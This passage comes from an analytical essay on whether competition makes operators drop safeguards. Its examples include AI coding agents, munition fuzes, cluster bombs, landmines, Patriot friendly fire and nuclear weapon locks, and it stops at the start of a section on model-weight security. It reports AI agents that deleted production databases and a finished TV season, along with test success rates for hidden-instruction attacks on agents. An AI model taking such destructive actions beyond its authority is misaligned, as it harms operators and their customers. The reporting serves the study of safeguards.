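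PocketOS lacked several safeguards. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower keys were available but that the set-up process made the broadest one easiest to create. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions ordered by software took effect immediately. The backups were also on the same storage volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway recovered the data, and about a week after the accident it announced that it had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software (Railway, 2026). The car rental firms had meanwhile lost a service they depended on, so even here the operator did not bear the whole loss.

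The cause of a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud division is in dispute. The Decoder, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reported that an AI coding tool had deleted and rebuilt a system that customers used, which took 13 hours. The tool had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires. Amazon blames a badly configured access role and says the same mistake could have happened with any tool. It also says that the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Afterwards, the company began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems.

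In both accounts, access controls failed, and in the newspaper's version, a safeguard that Amazon applied to people did not apply when an agent did the work. Amazon was also pressing employees to use such tools. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reported that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking them closely.

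Other operators have had less success recovering lost work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season and months of work in October 2026. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security products for AI agents, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The list can't give an accident rate because the number of agents that ran safely is unknown.

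### Carelessness or good judgement

People may be giving up protection for speed because they underrate losses they have never suffered. Personal experience is a poor guide to rare accidents. Someone who has completed 750 sessions without a serious loss can be fairly confident only that the chance of one is below about 1 in 250 per session. If a loss would cost $50,000, the expected loss could still be $200 per session. Yet those 750 sessions probably feel like proof that the agent is safe. The players in the AI race experiment likewise took no more care when their own maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%.

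Anthropic found that the longest stretches Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was gradual, with no sharp jump at each new model release, so better models were probably not the only reason people gave the agent more freedom. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all contributed.

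The case that going without a safeguard can be good judgement rests on how little some safeguards now add. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in its sample of business agents to be irreversible. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested several models against hidden instructions. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Without that check, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83% with OpenAI's automated review and 19.03% without it. A firm using one of the Claude models therefore lost much less protection by removing the check than a firm using GPT-5.6 Sol.

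Many users are also replacing prompts with automated checks. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were switching off checks altogether. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, now gives new users an automated check by default. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this check interrupts people in only about 7% of chats. Anthropic made the same change to most of its Claude Code plans in August 2026. It says that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pieces of code, though keener or more productive teams may have adopted it first.

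Good judgement explains the move to automated checks fairly well. It is a weaker explanation for the quarter of Claude Code sessions that began with prompts off, unless many of those ran in isolated workspaces where a mistake could do little damage. Anthropic's figures don't show how many did.

Operators did not keep the approval prompt, even though a large share of its benefit went to them. Most of the safeguards that firms added after accidents, such as separate databases and delayed deletion, take almost none of the user's time. This fits the prediction that competition puts the most pressure on slow safeguards. Amazon's mandatory review is an exception, because it takes a colleague's time. Several of the additions also came from suppliers, who stood to lose customers if the accidents continued.

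People sometimes keep safeguards that protect others after relaxing those that protect themselves. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer experiences, an engineer named Kai says he uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each comment himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him. He takes more care over work that affects other teams than over his own, perhaps because colleagues would notice a mistake and blame him for it.

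To tell carelessness from good judgement, a researcher would need to know what else protected each session that ran without prompts, and whether its owner had tested the backups. Sensible users would switch prompts off for a disposable experiment but keep them, or use something better, for a live customer database, while careless users would treat the two alike. The researcher could also ask users to estimate their chance of a serious loss and compare their answers with the measured rate per thousand sessions, including sessions that nobody flagged. Estimates far below that rate would show that users underestimate the danger. Comparing records of the same team before and during a rush to launch would show whether competition, and not just impatience with prompts, leads it to remove protection.

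## Conventional munitions: arming interlocks and limits on unexploded bombs

Firms have been choosing safeguards for AI agents for only a few years. Armies have been choosing them for explosives for much longer, and they can lose a war if they fall behind their rivals. Since the Second World War, they have kept the interlock that stops a munition from arming near its own crew. But the United States abandoned its 1% limit on dud bomblets a year before it was due to take effect.

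### How a fuze protects the crew

The main explosive in a warhead is hard to set off, so a fuze starts with a small, more sensitive charge called a detonator. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) describes a basic design in which a barrier separates the detonator from the rest of the explosive, so an accidental spark does no great harm. Arming the fuze removes the barrier. Some newer fuzes have no barrier and contain only insensitive explosives, which need a pulse of more than 500 volts to set them off. These fuzes arm by charging up.

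Two independent safety features keep a munition's fuze from arming too early, each responding to a different physical condition of launch. In an artillery shell, these conditions are typically the acceleration of firing and the spin that the barrel gives the shell. A shell in a crate that falls off a lorry may be jolted hard, but the fall won't spin it. A delay then keeps the fuze from arming until the shell is a safe distance from the gun. Nuclear weapons use safety devices based on a similar principle.

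When two safety features fail for unrelated reasons, their chances of failure multiply, so if each fails once in a thousand times, both fail together once in a million times. According to the U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), most fuzes up to the First World War relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads tended to go off by accident. The requirement for two launch conditions dates from the Second World War. Armies under extreme competitive pressure thus added a safeguard for their own side, as the hypothesis would predict.

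*MIL-STD-1316E* sets these limits on how often a fuze's safety system may fail:

| Phase | Fuze arms too early | Fuze goes off too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before the arming sequence begins | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the shell leaves the barrel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From the barrel to a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The standard first appeared before 1967. Its first revision came out around 1969, and its sixth, revision F, in 2017. The limits that Army engineers presented in 2024 match those in revision E. Engineers have also had to extend the rules to electronic fuzes, and revision E already required them to analyse any software that could remove a safety feature.

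The limits no longer apply once friendly forces are safe, and the Army divides its reviews in the same way. Its fuze board examines safety up to and just after launch, while a separate board deals with duds. The interlock also protects some outsiders, because the one-in-a-million limit covers shipping and storage, when an explosion could kill dockworkers or people living near a depot.

Protecting the crew can endanger people who cross the ground later, because a fuze that fails to arm keeps the crew safe but may leave live explosive on the ground. Fowler explains that making a fuze safer does not normally make it more reliable, and that the two aims sometimes conflict. He gives a reliability target of up to 99.5%, which still allows five failures in a thousand, or 5,000 times the rate allowed for arming before launch.

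The interlock has also faced pressure to save money. Fowler complained that shrinking budgets gave new engineers fewer chances to learn the work, and that the cautious approach was hard to follow in modern weapons programmes. He wanted the safety device to stay separate from the weapon's other parts, partly because its cost becomes hard to defend once engineers combine it with something else.

### The 1% limit

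The Pentagon issued its limit on duds in June 2008 and allowed no exceptions after 2018. Until then, any use of less reliable cluster munitions needed approval from a combatant commander, a senior officer who runs American operations in a region.

Civilians had the most to gain from fewer duds, but duds also endanger soldiers who advance over ground their own side has shelled. In 2002, Congress's auditors attributed about 80 American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War to unexploded bomblets. Duds also waste firepower. An army that cuts its dud rate from 10% to 1% gets 10% more explosions from the same number of shells, but it could get the same effect by firing 10% more of the old shells, which is probably cheaper than developing a new fuze.

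In November 2017 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defence, withdrew the deadline. "We must not lose our qualitative and quantitative competitive advantage", he wrote in a memo quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* (2017). According to the Congressional Research Service, he argued that cluster munitions can hit massed troops, moving targets and targets whose exact position is unknown. He said that budgets had not paid for enough replacements, while rivals had developed new ways to keep American forces at a distance. He also argued that cluster munitions may cause less unintended damage than the larger number of ordinary shells that would replace them, and later pointed to the risk of war with North Korea.

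These reasons concern what the military would give up by adopting the safeguard and its chance of winning. A State Department official said in 2008 that cluster munitions made up as much as half of the artillery and rocket support available to some units. Giving them up before replacements arrived would have significantly reduced firepower.

The new policy kept part of the standard. The Pentagon lets commanders use the old munitions in extreme situations, with no deadline to stop, but any it buys must either meet the 1% limit or have advanced features that reduce the danger from duds.

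Critics dispute both the military value of cluster munitions and the figures for how many bomblets fail to explode. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2017 that cluster munitions might be losing their military relevance as precision weapons improved. Manufacturers have claimed failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearers have often reported 10% to 30%. Bomblets fail more often when they land in mud or get caught in trees, and old ones fail more often than new ones. American and British forces fired up to 2 million bomblets in the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. A 1% failure rate would have left up to 20,000 duds, and a 10% rate up to 200,000.

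Even a self-destruct feature may perform far worse in the field than in a test. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) gives the example of Israel's M85 bomblet, whose manufacturer claimed that fewer than 0.1% would become hazardous duds. Researchers who examined strikes in Lebanon in 2006 found that about 10% had failed to explode. An army can therefore formally meet the limit while civilians get much less protection than the limit is meant to provide.

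### The new shells

In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a new cluster shell called the XM1208. The Intercept revealed the deal in February 2026 and put it at $210 million over three years. The contract allows orders of up to $829.1 million, according to Basmaci and Chappell's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*. In December 2025 the Army also began looking for American manufacturers that could make 30,000 of the shells a year.

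Each shell releases nine bomblets, which explode in the air. The shell is designed to have a dud rate below 1%, and the Army told The Intercept that it had passed all required tests and complied with Pentagon policy. There are no public data on how it performs in war. A year's production at the planned American rate would contain 270,000 bomblets. Firing all of them would leave up to 2,700 duds at the target rate, or 27,000 if the shell did as badly as the M85.

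With this purchase, the United States is returning to a weapon that 112 countries have banned by treaty, but it is also paying for a safeguard that mostly protects civilians. Critics reply that no dud rate makes the weapon acceptable. In an open letter reported in Responsible Statecraft's *New US cluster bombs pose ‘severe, foreseeable dangers’*, human rights groups and churches argued that bomblets scatter too widely for an army to confine them to military targets. A dud limit can't protect people from the attack itself. Leftover bomblets caused 117 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties recorded in 2025, and attacks caused the rest, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Since the 1960s, however, leftover bomblets have caused about three-quarters of recorded casualties.

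The shell's history also shows that when part of the loss reaches a manufacturer, it can change that firm's behaviour without keeping the weapon off the market. An Israeli company, Elbit, inherited the design when it bought another arms firm in 2018. Under pressure from investors in countries that had joined the treaty, Elbit cancelled production and promised to make no cluster weapons. Tomer, which belongs to the Israeli government and has no such restriction, took over the work, although a 2024 Army document still listed Elbit as a production partner.

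Some armies accept unexploded bombs on their own soil. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) records that both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in Ukraine. Ukraine's own farmers and soldiers will bear much of the harm from the duds its army leaves behind, but the country is fighting for its survival, which can outweigh that harm.

Most members of the treaty face no such threat. Human Rights Watch reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since countries adopted the treaty in 2008, which is a good record for a rule that mainly protects outsiders. Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, became the first member to withdraw, in March 2025.

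### What the United States kept on its landmines

Landmines allow a closer comparison because one Pentagon policy covers several safeguards on the same weapon. In June 2014 the Obama administration stopped producing and acquiring antipersonnel mines, and that September it ruled out using them anywhere except the Korean Peninsula, according to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*. The Trump administration removed the geographic limit in January 2020. The Biden administration restored it in June 2022, and on 2 December 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth removed it again.

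Hegseth ordered a new policy within 90 days and issued interim rules. The Pentagon published those rules under the administration's name for it, the Department of War (2025). The table shows how the rules affected each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Whom it protects | Interim rules |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction within 30 days | Civilians, and US troops who cross the ground later | Kept |
| Back-up that deactivates a mine if self-destruction fails | Civilians, and US troops who cross the ground later | Kept |
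| Mines dropped or fired from a distance must be detectable | Mine clearers, civilians and troops | Kept |
| No use outside Korea | Mostly civilians | Dropped |
| Destruction of old mines that never switch themselves off | Mostly civilians, if anyone ever used the mines | Dropped, except for unsafe or inoperable mines |

The safeguards that were kept protect American soldiers as well as civilians, while the two that were dropped protect mostly civilians. An army that wants to advance through its own minefield needs the mines to stop working. In 2020 Pentagon officials estimated a 6 in a million chance that an antipersonnel mine would stay active past its set time (The Washington Times, 2020), though the M85 is a reason to treat such figures with care.

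The pattern fits the hypothesis, but treaty law explains part of it. The United States has accepted an international protocol that requires remotely delivered antipersonnel mines to be detectable, to destroy themselves and to have a back-up in case self-destruction fails. It also applies the 30-day self-destruction limit to mines that soldiers lay by hand, which the protocol doesn't require, so law can't be the only reason for keeping self-destruction.

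Politics explains the timing better than competition. Two Democratic presidents imposed the geographic limit, and a Republican removed it twice. Biden restored it four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the military threat was clearly growing. Hegseth's case for dropping it follows the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) almost word for word, including the need to "regain its competitive advantages", so it is hardly a new assessment of the threat.

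The war in Ukraine, however, led the Biden administration to make exceptions to its own limits. In late 2024 it agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and twelve days later it approved a second shipment. American law also restricts exports of cluster munitions with dud rates above 1%, and Basmaci and Chappell count at least seven times that Biden waived that restriction for Ukraine.

Hegseth's 90 days ran out on 2 March 2026. On 3 April, in a letter, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked him what American landmine policy now was and about anti-tank mines found near Iranian villages in March. Four munitions experts identified mines in photographs from a residential area as American, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). If they are right, American forces used landmines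 for the first time in more than two decades.

### Protection or convenience

The interlock and the dud limit differ in how hard they are to adopt, as well as in whom they protect. The interlock is old, comes with every fuze and takes away almost none of the army's fighting power, since a shell arms long before it reaches a distant target. The dud limit required the Pentagon to replace its entire stockpile with weapons that engineers were still struggling to build. China, Russia and South Korea have all said they can't afford to replace theirs. The expense might have defeated the dud limit even if only American soldiers had benefited from it.

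The XM1208 supports this explanation. The Army accepts the 1% target when it orders a new shell, because reliability is then one requirement among many, but it rejected the same target when that meant giving up shells it already owned. The ban on mines outside Korea cost little money, but it also kept commanders from using weapons they had. Armies may decide whether to keep a safeguard by whether it leaves their weapons usable, regardless of whom it protects.

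Telling the two explanations apart requires a safeguard that protects an army's own side but makes a weapon harder to use, such as checking whether an aircraft is friendly before shooting at it.

### Would an army field an AI weapon that endangers its own side?

Some people who worry little about military AI expect armies to be careful with it out of self-interest. An AI weapon that attacks its own side kills trained soldiers and destroys expensive equipment. The commander will know about the failure at once, and the survivors will refuse to rely on the weapon. Commanders also can't plan operations around an unpredictable weapon. On this view, competition encourages caution, because an army that rushes out unreliable machines will lose to one that tests them properly.

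The history of fuzes supports the argument, since armies learned from accidents to their own people, wrote the lessons into a standard and kept to it for decades. But landmines are a counterexample. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the US Marine Corps, said in 1995, "We kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else." FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobby group, quotes this along with his remark that he knew of no case from Korea to the Gulf War in which American mines had truly channelled the enemy as intended. Gray may have been exaggerating, but he believed that his country had gone on using a weapon that mostly hurt its own troops.

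The Patriot air defence system is a closer precedent for AI, although its computer followed rules written by people. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, the computer classifies them, and the system can fire automatically unless the crew intervenes. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two accidents, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar after the aircraft's instruments warned of it.

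A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were also too broad. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system.

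In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's trouble in identifying friendly aircraft had shown up in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The US Army had therefore gone to war with a weapon that it had good reason to think might shoot down friendly aircraft.

One explanation is that the US Army ran the Patriots, while the victims flew for the Royal Air Force and the US Navy. Unlike a gun crew with a faulty fuze, a Patriot crew that fired at a friendly aircraft was in no danger from its mistake, but one that held fire against a real radar-seeking missile might die. Checking more carefully therefore protected other people at some risk to the crew. Whether a safeguard protects its own operator can thus depend on whether "operator" means the battery, the army or the whole coalition.

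The Patriot's defenders can fairly point out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and that the Defense Science Board estimated Patriots had observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, even an error rate of one in a million would cause a few accidents. The batteries were also protecting troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles, so more troops would have died if the batteries had been switched off. The panel also called for more human control over the system, which is how an army should respond to an accident if the self-interest argument is right.

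That response came only after three people had died, because warnings from exercises had not been enough to prompt it. Out of self-interest, an army is likely to fix faults in AI weapons that appear often in testing and kill the soldiers using them. Self-interest is a weaker safeguard against rare mistakes in the confusion of war, particularly when the side that fires first has the advantage and the victims belong to another service.

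It gives civilians even weaker protection. Friendly aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio signal, and an army could fit its soldiers and vehicles with something similar for an AI weapon to recognise. The weapon might then be very safe for that army but still mistake a farmer, who carries no transponder, for an enemy soldier.

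## Nuclear weapons: locks, safety devices and safer explosives

Some safeguards on nuclear weapons protect the weapons' owner but make the weapons heavier, weaker or slower to use. These safeguards help show whether armies judge a safeguard by whom it protects or by how much it hinders fighting.

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off otherwise. These requirements conflict, because a lock that stops unauthorised use could also block an authorised launch if the code failed to arrive. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) quotes a 1984 directive in which the Pentagon asked for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which put the need to fight ahead of safety.

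### Three safeguards and the people they protect

A permissive action link is a lock that interrupts a weapon's arming circuits until someone enters the right code. According to a history of these locks published by Columbia University, the earliest had three-digit combinations. The latest take 12 digits, and too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock disables the weapon until it goes back to the factory. Without a lock, a thief, an ally or a rogue officer might be able to use the weapon. The people at the target would suffer first, but the weapon's owner could face retaliation for an attack it did not order.

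An environmental sensing device stops a warhead from arming until it has experienced the motions of its planned flight. A missile warhead, for example, should undergo strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration. Artillery fuzes work on the same principle. In modern American weapons, one switch closes only when the warhead senses the right flight path, and another only when it receives a coded signal from the operator. The chance that both fail in an accident is meant to be below one in a million. A third component is deliberately weak, so that a fire destroys it before the switches can fail and leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

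Insensitive high explosive protects against a different accident. In most nuclear weapons, a shell of chemical explosive surrounds a plutonium core and compresses it to start the nuclear explosion. A crash or fire can set off the shell without causing a nuclear explosion but still scatter plutonium, which can cause cancer if inhaled. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, report that conventional explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200. But insensitive explosive holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

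| Safeguard | Who loses if it goes | Type | Price to the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | People at the target, and the owner through retaliation | Mixed | A launch might be late or fail |
| Sensing device | Crews, their base and people nearby | Mainly self-protecting | Little weight or money |
| Insensitive explosive | Crews, their base and nearby towns | Self-protecting for the country, mixed for the service | Range, explosive power or number of warheads |

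The people who build warheads are also at risk. Facing South's *A Big Bang and a Whimper* (1982) describes an accident at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, where a worker following standard procedure struck a sensitive explosive with a rubber mallet. The explosion killed him and two colleagues. The Navy soon began returning warheads that contained the same explosive, but the reason stayed secret until the victims' families went to court.

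### A cheap safeguard that took years

If operators readily adopt safeguards that protect themselves, sensing devices and their switches should have spread quickly. They were fairly simple and cheap, and the military already knew about the danger. In 1961 a B-52 crash near Goldsboro, North Carolina, triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the plane's two nuclear bombs.

Sandia National Laboratory developed the modern system in 1972, and the first bombs that used it entered service in 1977. Yet by early 1990 only 52% of American weapons had it. The SRAM-A, a missile carried by bombers that stood ready for take-off, lacked it. Warnings about the missile began in 1974, because an engine fire could have spread its plutonium or possibly caused a nuclear explosion. The defence secretary took it off those bombers only in June 1990, after the danger became public.

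The House Armed Services Committee's report attributes the slow pace of such modifications partly to a limited budget that gave priority to new weapons. The arms race could therefore delay even a safeguard that barely affected a weapon's performance, because the money to install it could also buy more weapons. The delay may have been easier to accept because no American accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion.

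### Locks on the weapons in Europe

Coded locks began as a response to allied forces holding American weapons. An American inspection team found a foreign aircraft in Europe ready for take-off, with American nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

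The American military resisted the locks for a long time. A lock adds one more way for an authorised attack to fail, and a commander whose weapons don't work in a war bears the loss immediately. According to the Columbia University history, the military eventually accepted locks because they gave it more freedom. It could keep control of locked weapons while spreading them over many sites in a crisis, which made them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture.

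Installation was still slow. When two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, came into conflict in 1974, the American defence secretary learned that many short-range nuclear weapons had no coded locks and that some commanders from the two countries wanted the weapons. Fitting the locks took another two years.

In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. This was probably because improved locks came with new weapons, while older weapons had to wait for funding, as they did for electrical safety devices. Mechanical locks also met the demand for some kind of lock, although they gave much less protection than the improved ones. A thief who tried one combination every ten seconds could go through all 1,000 combinations of a three-digit lock in under three hours.

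When the B-1 bomber carried nuclear weapons, its crew could not unlock them from the cockpit, apparently because leaving out that equipment saved money. Until the United States took its bombers off nuclear alert in 1991, the weapons on alert B-1s were therefore unlocked before take-off, with a separate coded device to prevent their release.

The Navy did not use coded locks on its submarine missiles because no foreign forces had custody of them, thieves could hardly reach them, and a submarine at sea might not receive a code. A launch instead required several keys and the cooperation of most of the crew. Drell and colleagues noted in 1990 that a submarine crew could physically launch its missiles without any information from outside, and asked whether this should continue. The Navy later added a control device to its submarines.

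### The Minuteman code

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had made the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles useless by setting it to eight zeros. He said the Air Force kept the zeros until 1977 because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that when Congress asked, the Air Force replied that such a code "has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile.

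Blair (2015) answered by citing the missile's 1973 technical manual, which gives eight zeros as the normal setting of the code switches. The manual's launch checklist has no step for entering another code. A crew member turned a switch to unlock the missiles. The document is strong evidence for Blair's account of how the panel worked, whether or not the Air Force regarded the zeros as a code.

Where the code was kept matters more than its exact digits. Blair also quotes a declassified Air Force history on how the 1977 changes removed the enabling code from the launch control centres. Before then, the crew had everything it needed to unlock the missiles, and the main barrier was a rule that two people had to watch each other. Today, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, the codes come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command.

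The 1977 change came about because the Air Force wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers. Each officer would be on duty more often, so the Air Force decided to let one of the two crew members sleep during a shift. With only one person awake, the two-person rule no longer gave enough protection, and the Air Force needed a technical barrier. The Columbia University history gives another reason, a growing awareness in the early 1970s that insiders might misuse the weapons. Both may be true, but the lock became much easier to accept once it helped reduce staff costs.

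### The Trident warheads

In 1983 the United States chose conventional explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's new Trident II submarine missile. Planners wanted the missile to carry eight W88s over its full range. With insensitive explosive, they would have had to accept one of three losses:

- a modest reduction in each warhead's explosive power
- about 10% less range, which would have left some targets out of reach or given submarines less ocean to hide in
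- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight

The missile's layout added to the danger. To save space, its designers put the warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, which contains propellant that can detonate. If the motor exploded while a crew was loading the missile, fragments could hit the warheads and set off their explosive. Drell and colleagues calculated that a safer propellant in that stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4%.

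An explosion in one typical warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind, compared with about one square kilometre for a fire. The crew would be closest, but the Navy's Trident bases are also near Seattle and Jacksonville. The researchers John Harvey and Stefan Michalowski estimated that a large release of plutonium at either base would cause between 20 and 3,000 additional cancer deaths over 30 years, Stanford University News Service reported. Cleaning up a contaminated city could cost billions of dollars. Public outcry might also end the Trident programme, depriving the Navy of one of its most important weapons.

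The Drell panel, which had examined nuclear safety for Congress, called for an immediate national review of all missiles that lacked the safer materials, but it did not tell the Navy to withdraw its missile. Production of the W88 had stopped because the plant that made its plutonium cores was closed, and the panel wanted the government to consider redesigning the missile during the pause. The panel was firmer about weapons carried by aircraft, recommending insensitive explosive and fire-resistant cores in every nuclear bomb and cruise missile.

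Defenders of the Trident design had a reasonable case. Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, judged that the W88 warhead met existing safety requirements, although insensitive explosive would have made it safer. Explosions had scattered plutonium in only two American accidents, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968. Both involved bombers, whose weapons face a greater risk of a violent crash than submarine warheads do. The officials who gave up insensitive explosive for performance in 1983 had also thought the safety gain from using it almost insignificant.

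The Navy then found a cheaper way to reduce the risk. It stopped loading missiles into submarines with their warheads attached, so an exploding motor could no longer set off the warheads during loading, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), a review for a group critical of the weapons laboratories. In 1993 the Pentagon official John Deutch told Congress that changing the W88's explosive was not worth the cost of more than $3 billion, and a Navy admiral said it would not improve safety. Drell himself later opposed changing the nuclear parts of warheads if a test ban prevented the United States from testing the new designs.

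The decision rule shows why the expense was hard to justify. A $3 billion redesign could not save money by preventing a $3 billion clean-up, even if an accident were otherwise certain. If the accident would also end a programme worth $100 billion, the redesign would have to cut the chance of an accident by about three percentage points to be worthwhile. Loading the warheads separately had probably already brought the chance below three percent.

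Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, also estimated that improvements would cost several billion dollars but expected only minor effects on operations. They calculated that a safer propellant would shrink the submarines' patrol area by 8% to 13%, and that removing one of the eight warheads would restore all the lost range. After the Cold War, money and the need for nuclear tests had become larger obstacles than lost performance.

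### What later warheads use

The Navy's next warhead, the W93, will probably have the safer explosive. NNSA (2023), the agency responsible for American warheads, promises better safety and security without a new nuclear test, because the main nuclear parts will come from designs already in service or previously tested. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the W93 would contain insensitive explosive but weigh less than the Navy's current warheads, which would require cutting weight elsewhere in the design.

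Physics Today's *Take your pick* (2020) explains that the requirement to carry eight warheads per missile ruled out the bulkier explosive. Missiles now carry four or five, which leaves more room. The crews and port towns need the same protection as before, but providing it now reduces the missile's performance less. The Drell panel predicted this in 1990, observing that a safer Trident with fewer warheads could fly even farther than the existing missile.

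The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports a planned budget of $1.1 billion for the W93 in fiscal year 2027, when engineers are due to begin developing it in detail. Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, told Congress that production should begin in the mid-2030s, about half a century after the W88's explosive was chosen. NNSA finished refurbishing the W88 in December 2025, but it still uses conventional explosive.

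### Helping a rival to be safe

A country can also benefit from safeguards on its rival's weapons. If a Soviet officer had launched a missile without permission, it would probably have hit the United States or one of its allies. American leaders therefore had a selfish reason to want good locks on Soviet weapons. Some models of AI races include a similar shared risk, in which one lab's carelessness destroys all the others.

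In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared such technology. Between 1961 and 1963, the United States passed basic ideas about controlling nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union, but it later withheld more complex devices from China and Pakistan. The basic idea that a crew should need a code to use its weapon is easy to explain. But a complex device may sit deep inside the warhead, so engineers who help another country install one may have to discuss how both countries' warheads work.

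Better locks could also make a rival more dangerous. American commanders accepted locks because locks let them disperse their weapons more safely, and a rival could use locks for the same purpose. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes a similar problem with AI, where helping China with safety might also advance its AI capabilities. It suggests that discussing incident reporting or ways of managing risk may be safer than sharing technical work. It also concludes from the nuclear case that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible.

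The rival must also want the help. The Columbia University history dates the first American approach to the Soviet Union about coded locks to 1971, perhaps because it includes only offers of design details. The Soviet government was not interested and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". A former Soviet general later implied that the country had technical controls at some point.

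### A divided operator

The people who ran the American arsenal had different reasons to care about each safeguard. A president risked having someone else take the country to war. Thomas Power headed Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, and one general who served under him later said he had worried that Power was unstable and had the means to launch the force. Power's command, however, could lose a war if a lock blocked an authorised launch. Crews risked an explosion beside them, but they did not choose the explosive or the missile's range.

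These divisions also affected safety reviews. The House Armed Services Committee's report describes two groups that examined each weapon's safety. The service that used the weapon always chaired them, and most of their members usually reported to that service. Members could therefore damage their careers by objecting to a design. The Energy Department was supposed to balance the military's interests, but for more than three years it had no permanent head of its weapons programmes.

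The Drell panel proposed independent teams that would look for faults and could take unresolved disputes directly to senior officials. It also wanted the Energy Department to chair the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal, whenever the council discussed safety. If experts disagreed about a weapon, its supporters would have to prove it was safe.

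## Protecting model weights from theft

A coded lock on a nuclear weapon is designed to make the weapon useless to a thief, but AI models have nothing similar. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that a developer's misuse filters work only while the developer controls the weights. A thief can run a stolen copy without the filters.

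The thief also gets a model that the developer paid to train. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model of that generation would have cost less than a cent per thousand words.

Weight security is the clearest example of a safeguard that protects both the developer and the public, because a single theft can harm both. A developer can keep its tests for faults and drop those for dangerous abilities, but securing the weights protects both its investment and the public. The developer still chooses how capable a thief to defend against, and stopping more capable thieves costs more.

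### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels (SL), each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds | Main cost |
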